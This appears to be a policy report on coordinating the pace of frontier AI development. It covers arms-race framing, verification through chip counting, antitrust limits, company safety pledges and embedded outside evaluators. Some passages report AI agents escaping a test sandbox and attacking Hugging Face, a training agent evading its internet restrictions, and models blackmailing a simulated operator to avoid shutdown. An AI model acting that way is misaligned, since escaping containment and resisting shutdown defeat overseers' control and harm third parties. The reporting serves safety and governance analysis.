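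The standard reply is to make restraint conditional, with each side slowing down only as long as the other does. This protects a country from being exploited for long, but only if it detects cheating in time to respond. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the United States would be restraining itself for its own safety, not as a favour to an adversary. That answers the objection that restraint is too generous better than the objection that it is naive, because a country acting in its own interest can still misjudge its rival.

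Some cooperation may also be harmful even if everyone keeps their promises. Companies that share research can advance faster, and *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* finds that such deals increase the expected damage unless the companies pay for the extra risk. Unlike a common safety standard, a shared shortcut to more powerful AI does not serve the purpose of cooperative development.

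### How the rivals describe the race

American politicians often describe AI as a contest that someone will win. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to get artificial general intelligence first. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. These statements mostly assume that the prize is large and that the winner will keep control of it, and those beliefs make the race look like a prisoner's dilemma.

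Many people who build AI describe something closer to a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others will. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signatories wanted the option to slow down, but they did not ask anyone to do so.

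Chinese leaders have sounded more cooperative in international speeches. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car, saying that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. His warning was also a complaint about American restrictions, so it doesn't show that China would accept limits on itself. China's 2017 national plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

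Rendall and his co-authors think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but some Chinese companies may be. Roussel and his co-authors report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment, and that American opponents of a pause cited it as a reason not to stop. Chinese observers can also draw conclusions about the United States from its companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes Chinese military researchers who linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to those of the United States.

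Speeches like these are weak evidence about which game a government is playing. A government that hopes to race alone has as much reason to praise cooperation as one that wants it, because both want their rivals to slow down. A government would reveal more by giving something up, for example by letting foreign inspectors see how it uses its chips.

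## What would an agreement contain, and how would anyone check it?

Rivals could agree to something as small as telling one another when a model misbehaves, or as large as building advanced AI together. They don't have to start with foreign inspectors. The table orders the main options by how much they demand, and the last column shows how each fits cooperative development's rule that no single actor should dominate.

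| Arrangement | Who takes part | What each party gives up | Does it avoid a dominant actor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings and incident reports | Developers, perhaps through a government office | Some secrecy, and the chance to keep failures quiet | Yes |
| Testing each other's models | Two or more developers | Control over what a rival learns about an unreleased model | Yes |
| Common standards with outside audit | Developers and their governments | The right to be sole judge of their own safety | Yes, unless only the largest companies can afford to comply |
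| Benefits for states that accept the standards | Leading AI states and states without frontier developers | Leaders share technology; the others accept rules | Within the group, but the group may dominate outsiders |
| A coordinated slowdown on agreed signs of danger | Every frontier developer, and probably their governments | Revenue, and safety from rivals who cheat | Yes, if it binds everyone equally |
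| A joint project | Several states, with companies as partners | In most versions, independent development | Usually not |

### Warnings, tests and audits

A developer that catches its model hiding mistakes can warn its rivals without explaining how it trained the model. The rivals may then avoid the same failure, and the developer loses little. States could pool scientific evidence in a similar way. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, in which experts would try to agree on the technology's risks and benefits. One precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose most recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. A commission on AI would have had far less research to draw on, which would have given governments more room to push for the conclusions they preferred.

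The same paper suggests an AI Safety Project that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. But developers might refuse to grant that access, and the project could draw researchers away from companies where their safety work would do more good.

Letting a rival test a model requires more trust. The rival's staff know where faults are likely and have a strong motive to find them, but they also get an early look at a competitor's product. An outside evaluator is less likely to misuse what it sees. In his September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposed placing evaluators such as METR inside frontier companies, with ongoing access much like an employee's. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis of the essay by the law firm Holland & Knight, this access would cover internal systems, training processes and safety practices. Such evaluators could notice a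 problem during training, when the developer can still fix it easily.

Auditors need a standard to check against. Ho and his co-authors would have an Advanced AI Governance Organization set international standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The mildest form of monitoring is for countries to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, goes further by checking whether countries have adopted good rules, and bodies of this kind sometimes check enforcement too. The most intrusive option is to send inspectors into large data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends them into nuclear plants. Ho and his co-authors expect more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on.

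They also consider why a reluctant country would join. States already close their airspace to flights from countries that the International Civil Aviation Organization hasn't certified, and they could similarly refuse AI from countries that the new organisation hadn't certified. This would put pressure on a country that depends on selling AI abroad, but much less on China, whose developers have a huge market at home.

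Standards also take a long time to negotiate. A frontier model is outdated and widely available within a year, so a standard that took two years to write could describe systems nobody uses any more. Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of leading states could deal with urgent risks first and admit others later, but states that join later may resent rules they didn't help write.

An audit also achieves little if nobody has to act on it. September's White House accord adds a board committee to follow up on the outside auditors' reports, but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

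### Paying states to accept the rules

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a bargain in which the United States and its democratic allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe AI widely, and stop non-members from undercutting either commitment. The members could enforce it because they control most of the supply of advanced chips and can deny them to countries that refuse the rules. The title comes from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, in which he promised that the United States would spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers.

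The nuclear precedent is mixed. Eisenhower's speech led to the IAEA, which still inspects nuclear sites around the world. But in 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI makes this problem worse, because the same model that helps a hospital's chemists may also help someone make a poison. Ho and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership that would develop or buy advanced AI and give member countries access. It would face the same problem, because the systems most useful for defence would probably also be among the most dangerous to spread.

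It is uncertain whether *Chips for Peace* counts as cooperative development. Several companies in the group could stay at the frontier, and its rules would favour careful ones. But if China stayed outside, the members would be using their control of chips to hold back their main rival, an approach close to Amodei's entente. How far the plan differed from the entente would depend on whether China could join on the same terms as everyone else and believed that it could.

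### Slowing down on agreed signs of danger

In a coordinated slowdown, developers accept real losses before anything has gone badly wrong. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes tying the slowdown to the automation of AI research. Governments would first define the thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Companies that crossed one would then have incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They would lose much less than in a complete stop, because they would still have products to sell and work for their engineers.

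Fist and colleagues aren't certain that even this would do more good than harm, since governments might carry it out badly. They want any policy to avoid disadvantaging cautious companies and countries, or creating a regulator that a few companies could use to concentrate power. Both risks are greater when companies arrange a slowdown among themselves, because the leading companies could agree on terms that also keep newcomers out.

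Their design would be hard to inspect because the same chips can run both safety and capability experiments, and a single result may serve both purposes. A complete halt to large training runs is cruder but easier to check, because inspectors only have to establish that no such run is happening.

### Building it together

States would give up the most in a joint project. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, but RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five separate concepts behind the phrase. A shared laboratory would fit cooperative development well if it only studied safety, because companies would still build the models, but not if it replaced those companies.

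Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that CERN and the Manhattan Project are poor models because artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have mainly commercial uses, not scientific or military ones. It prefers Intelsat, the organisation that countries founded in 1964 to build and own a global system of communications satellites. The United States had the best technology and began with a share of about 61%. Other members invested, had a say in decisions and used the satellites. The permanent agreement of the 1970s capped any member's vote at 40%. This model is appealing for AI because a leader could share power gradually without giving up its lead at the start. The precedent is less encouraging for bringing in rivals, since the Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own organisation.

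A later proposal from the same research group, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, conflicts directly with cooperative development. It attributes most of the benefit of such a project to having a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and to making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. A monopoly would end the race between developers, but it would also remove any rival able to resist a dictatorship.

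Another alternative, open global investment, comes closer to cooperative development. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under a government's rules, with shares owned by people and institutions around the world. Foreign shareholders would profit from a success and so have less reason to fear it, which is one way of raising the loser's share of the prize. If there were several such companies, the arrangement would respect the rule against dominance. Shares might not reassure a foreign government much, though, because the host country could seize them in a crisis. The proposal is designed to reduce that risk but can't remove it.

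### When cooperation looks like a cartel

Rival companies that agree to sell less, or to improve their products more slowly, usually break competition law. The main US statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output or innovation, which is what the Act is supposed to prevent. A later law on joint research, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives only partial protection. It requires courts to weigh a venture's benefits against its harms and can spare companies from triple damages, but it doesn't permit them to delay products together.

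In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The suit claims that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). But a Sherman Act conspiracy requires an agreement, and executives can praise the same idea without having agreed to anything.

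Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, an article in French, collects the views of several competition lawyers:

- John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies trapped themselves by talking about slowing down. They could have talked about developing safety procedures together, with later releases as a mere consequence.
- David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the law already protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe. In his view they increase output in the long run.
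- Roger Alford, another former official of the division, warns of the opposite danger. Companies that jointly agreed not to deploy safety measures could face charges of manipulating quality.

Carmakers in Europe made roughly the mistake Alford describes. They worked together on technology to clean exhaust gases, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion for that agreement. A safety pact should therefore set a minimum that any company may exceed, because companies that promise one another to do no more than the minimum have formed a cartel.

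American officials, past and present, mostly think an antitrust exemption is unnecessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as saying that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor, Lina Khan, also considers existing law sufficient. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited frontier laboratories to come and discuss any concerns. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that genuine safety and security work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

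Woodward pointed to a 2014 statement in which the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns by sharing technical details about cyberattacks, such as an attack's signatures and how to stop it. That precedent fits warnings about dangerous model behaviour well but, as Mondaq points out, it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, the abilities of their models or the timing of releases.

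The exemption proposed in Congress is narrow too. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff to let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defence bill, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) also reports an attempt to add it. As described, the proposal would not authorise companies to agree on a slowdown. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't need a waiver, but those talks didn't appear to cover a slowdown either.

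Opponents suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose other ways to structure safety talks. Supporters of cooperation mostly want to know what is allowed. In May, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, asked for official guidance on when AI companies may coordinate on safety (CNAS 2026), and by October the Justice Department was reportedly considering an update. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether a joint slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

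Competition law does little to stop companies from sharing warnings and testing models, but it is a serious obstacle to a private agreement to slow development. Governments could largely remove that obstacle by requiring the slowdown themselves, because companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring with one another. A legal requirement would also bind companies that would never have signed an agreement.

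### What inspectors can count

A frontier training run needs many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors can count these chips, even though nobody can tell from outside a data centre what its computers are learning. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set out an early verification scheme based on tracking chips. Governments would track them from the factory so that nobody could gather a large hidden stock. Software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on, and developers would keep records that could prove which training run produced those weights. Shavit wanted inspectors to be able to confirm all this without learning the developer's secrets.

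Inspectors could track chips from the factory by comparing sales records with what data centres declare. Suppose manufacturers report selling a country a million advanced chips, and its data centres declare 960,000. Some of the missing 40,000 may have broken, and others may be in storage or in small businesses that don't have to declare them. But 40,000 chips are enough for a very large training run, so a 4% error in the accounts could hide the kind of run inspectors are looking for. Unique identification numbers would help them trace each chip.

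Inspectors would next make sure that no chips enter or leave a declared site unrecorded. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that both sides monitor the entrances, using the fences and cameras that large data centres already have. It rates this as highly feasible within two years and cites the START treaty on nuclear weapons as a precedent. Cameras inside the building would monitor for anyone adding, removing or altering chips. Electricity use gives a rough check on the number of chips, but this is difficult to estimate when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with ordinary ones.

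Governments may come to accept more inspection than they first allow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, aerial photographs, seismographs and spies. By 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in START to let each other's inspectors onto their territory. For AI, the paper proposes starting with trial inspections of only the largest chip clusters. Inspectors could open randomly chosen racks and check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

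Inspectors can detect a large forbidden run by checking a small random sample of chips. If a developer has used 5% of its chips for the run, and the logs on those chips are accurate, checking 60 chips at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, because 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.95. The chance is about the same whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million. If the run used only 0.1% of the chips, the same check would find it about 6% of the time.

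Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban large-scale training but let companies keep running existing services such as ChatGPT. Running a finished model, called inference, needs less communication between chips than training does, so the draft would allow its technical body to limit how fast chips can exchange data. The chips could then serve customers but not easily train a large model. The draft also cites the IAEA's growing use of round-the-clock surveillance between inspections.

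A secret project needs engineers, managers and electricians, any of whom might report it even if monitoring equipment misses it. If 200 people know about the project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that somebody does. If fear reduces each person's chance to 0.1%, that falls to 18%. An agreement that relied heavily on such reports would therefore be more likely to detect violations in a country that protects whistleblowers than in one that imprisons them. Even in the United States, protection varies from place to place. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* mentions Connecticut's law, which concentrates on internal reporting of risks and on protecting whistleblowers.

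### Checking one declared training run

Suppose an agreement limits any training run to 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that California uses to define a frontier model. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. A developer declares that it used 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, which is about the top speed of an Nvidia H100. Chips often have to wait for data, so the developer declares a utilisation of 40%, meaning that they averaged 40% of that speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, and the total is

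20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 = 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This figure from the chips is well below the limit. Inspectors can check it against the developer's records, because training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. If the records describe 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the run should have taken about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is close to the figure from the chips.

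The agreement shows that the account is consistent, but the account could still be false. In the next table, one part of the declaration changes at a time.

| What really happened | Operations | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| The run was as declared | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Utilisation was 60% | 9.3 × 10²⁵ | Barely |
| The run lasted 150 days | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Another 15,000 chips took part elsewhere | 1.09 × 10²⁶ | No |
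| The chips used 8-bit numbers, which doubles their top speed | 1.24 × 10²⁶ | No |

Inspectors could use cameras and entrance checks to confirm that the site had 20,000 chips, and electricity meters to tell whether they were busy for 90 days or 150. But they couldn't tell from these whether the chips were using 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and whether the developer kept the agreement depends only on that. To be sure from the number of chips and running time alone, inspectors would have to assume 8-bit numbers and perfect utilisation, and so could approve no more than about 6,400 chips for 90 days. That limit would forbid many harmless runs. Shavit therefore also wanted records from inside the chips. With saved weights and a record of the training data, inspectors could repeat short stretches of the run and check whether they got the same result.

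Even a complete and honest count of training operations would leave a lot unknown. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes as many operations as training the one in the declaration, so the total doesn't reveal which of the two the developer built. It also doesn't show whether training began from an earlier model that had already used most of the limit, or whether the new model can design a virus, which someone would have to test.

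### What the checks would miss

A limit on operations becomes less useful as methods improve. In 2023 Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. Some of the fall comes from cheaper chips, which inspectors can count, and the rest comes from better algorithms, which can be emailed to a rival. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection.

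Developers can also divide a run among several sites. If the rules cover only data centres with more than 5,000 chips, five sites with 4,000 each could together provide the 20,000 chips in the example. Training normally requires chips to exchange data constantly, which would be slow between sites, but newer methods need less communication. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small language models on separate groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual, with no loss of quality. Such methods also weaken the draft treaty's plan to prevent training by limiting communication. They make the factory's accounts more important, because a secret run needs the same number of chips wherever they are.

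Research that consists mostly of inference is the hardest activity to classify. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes huge numbers of attempts at a task, and producing them looks much like serving customers. An AI system that designs experiments or writes code for its successor is also doing inference, and this work is the most likely to speed up takeoff. A treaty that restricted only large training runs would not cover it, while one that restricted inference would affect every company that uses AI. Fist and colleagues avoid part of this problem by setting their thresholds for automated research instead of computing power, but inspectors would then have to judge what the research is for.

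Inspections can reveal secrets. An inspector who sees how a developer connects its chips may learn how to train models faster, and knowing where an army keeps its computers makes them easier to attack. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* therefore recommends investing in ways to prove compliance without exposing sensitive information, such as trusted hardware that can confirm a fact about a computation while concealing the rest. Each side would need to believe that the other hadn't built a hidden flaw into the hardware. Fist and colleagues also want the American government to speed up development of this technology, so it is ready if an agreement becomes necessary.

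RAND's researchers, who modelled two rival states, conclude that a government must know what its own AI companies are doing before it can prove to anyone else that they are keeping an agreement. They recommend registers of computing power, licences, facility audits and incident reports, and treat these as part of national security. They add that a state might benefit from helping its rival build the same capacity, because the strength of the agreement is limited by the side that finds transparency more burdensome.

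By that standard, the United States isn't ready. Tam reported in November 2026 that several bills in Congress would require independent audits, incident reports and evaluations before release, but none had become law. California's disclosure law, SB 53, also requires large developers to report critical incidents, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These state laws give the public some useful information, but they don't create a national record of who is using chips, how many they are using and for what purpose.

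Better checks would also lose much of their deterrent effect towards the end of a race. In RAND's model, rivals keep an agreement partly because a state that cheated would be punished later, and the time left for punishment runs out as AGI approaches. Suppose cheating gains a state 12 units of benefit, its rival needs three months to detect it, and punishment then takes away one unit a month until AGI arrives. The threat deters cheating only if AGI is at least 15 months away, or 12 months with instant detection. If the state would also lose five units of benefit after AGI arrived, those thresholds would fall to ten and seven months. RAND recommends creating penalties of this kind early, while the ordinary threat of punishment can still persuade both sides to accept them.

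## What have rival developers and governments agreed to, and have they kept to it?

Rival developers and governments have agreed to share information, publish policies, test one another's models and hold talks, but they have not yet signed anything as demanding as a verified limit on training. It helps to judge each arrangement by asking who signed it, what it requires, who checks compliance, and what the signatories did when keeping to it meant giving something up. The last question is the most revealing, because it is easy to promise something already planned.

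### Early promises between companies

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that supports safety research and shares good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about security flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Members decide what to report and the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any company has ever shared information that damaged its own interests. All six members were American, which limited what the Forum could do about competition with China.

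Companies' commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies signed and four joined later. The signatories included Chinese developers such as Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the model's risks below the thresholds.

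That last promise resembles the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped from its own policy in February 2026. But each company sets its own Seoul thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them, so it would be hard to prove that anyone had broken the promise.

METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks in 2025, but some companies were late with their safety documents. Elon Musk's company xAI produced a draft framework in time for the Paris summit, promised a final version within three months, and published it about three months late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published the model's safety documentation, and 60 British politicians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.

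In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on how other dangerous industries manage risk. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from every framework would have scored 52%. Hardly any frameworks specified the capabilities at which the company would pause development, which was the most demanding part of what the companies had promised in Seoul.

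### Two rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. They relaxed some of the usual safeguards so the testers could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic examined four OpenAI models for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and attempts to undermine human oversight. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted manipulation by users, made up facts, or schemed.

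Some findings reflected poorly on the company that published them. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures. It also found that two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were much too willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid a shutdown. In OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more mistakes.

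The exercise also survived a dispute between the companies. At the beginning of August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. But the companies tested only models that were already public, so their findings could not have delayed a release, and neither company had promised to repeat the exercise.

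### Governments compare their tests

The international network of AI safety institutes, which did not include China, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union.

The network's members wanted to know whether different governments would get the same results from testing the same model. In a first trial, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1. A larger group then tried over 6,000 prompts in ten languages and found that a model's safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. Human and AI judges also disagreed about some of the answers. In mid-2025 the network tested whether AI agents would leak private data, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

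Any agreement on common standards will need this kind of work, because two countries can't enforce the same threshold if they measure it differently. But the network has no power over developers, and members have given up very little by taking part. When talk of "safety" became unpopular in American politics, the United States removed the word from its institute's name, and in December 2025 the network removed it too. The technical work continued under the new names.

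### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the models tested were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with reduced refusals. The agents escaped from the test environment, reached the internet, and attacked Hugging Face in search of solutions to the test. METR's investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

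None of the agreements described so far assigned an outsider to monitor a test like this. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

OpenAI then held back several times, to its own disadvantage. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*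 (2026) reported that the company had also decided not to go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

It is unclear whether the September pause has ended. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to work on Firefox in November, so either the pause didn't cover that model or OpenAI had lifted at least part of it. But OpenAI had finished the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, before the pause, so this doesn't show that the company had resumed training more capable models. Since OpenAI imposed the pause on itself, it decides what the pause covers and when it ends.

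### A request for brakes

Later in July, in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of frontier companies asked for tools to control the pace of automated AI research. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise the letter, which now has more than 1,200 signatures. The signatories include Meta AI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

They agree that someone should build the brakes, but not on who should control them or whether anyone should use them. The Decoder describes some of the disagreements:

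- Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive.
- Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked reaction to a crisis.
- John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, sees the letter mainly as a way for everyone to learn that others also see a need to coordinate. He would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

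Another signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wants companies to coordinate to slow down now. So many senior people could sign because the letter left open whether companies should do this. The letter is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but weak evidence that they would accept any particular limit.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable swarm, no better aligned than OpenAI's, could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take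 over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can teach them much more, and he believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained them even a year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability.

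His plan has three steps. First, every frontier company admits the embedded evaluators described earlier, whom he compares to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

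According to ABC News, Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be hardest. He compares this to Cold War treaties that limited each side's missiles but left both with a deterrent.

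Anthropic committed only to the first step. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and promised to match it. Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Keeping capabilities from the public would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

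### Did the evaluators get in?

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

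These terms required some negotiation. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, about two months after Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fall short of what Altman had promised. Each assessor gets the materials that OpenAI thinks its particular task needs:

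- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI would notice the reasoning behind such an attempt.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access.
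- Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.
- Transluce is the fourth.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI still has a lot of room to obstruct, because an employee's account may be the only evidence of a problem that nobody wrote down.

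Nobody yet knows how either company would treat a finding that seriously hurt it, such as one that a profitable model was unsafe to release. In November, the month Anthropic went public, METR reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This was alarming for safety, but Anthropic had little reason to suppress it, because its own investor documents, according to Punto Informatico's *Dario Amodei*, described each generation of Claude as speeding up the next.

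### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. OpenAI says its assessments fulfill the accord.

The accord includes Meta and Musk's company, which had made no promise like Altman's. But the companies choose their own auditors, and the accord isn't legally binding, as Trump conceded by calling it "morally binding". It also commits them to less than Amodei's first step, since a company could use outside auditors without giving them anything like an employee's access. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI mentions the accord and not Altman's pledge so that it can claim to have kept its word by meeting the weaker of the two promises.

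### Fourteen days

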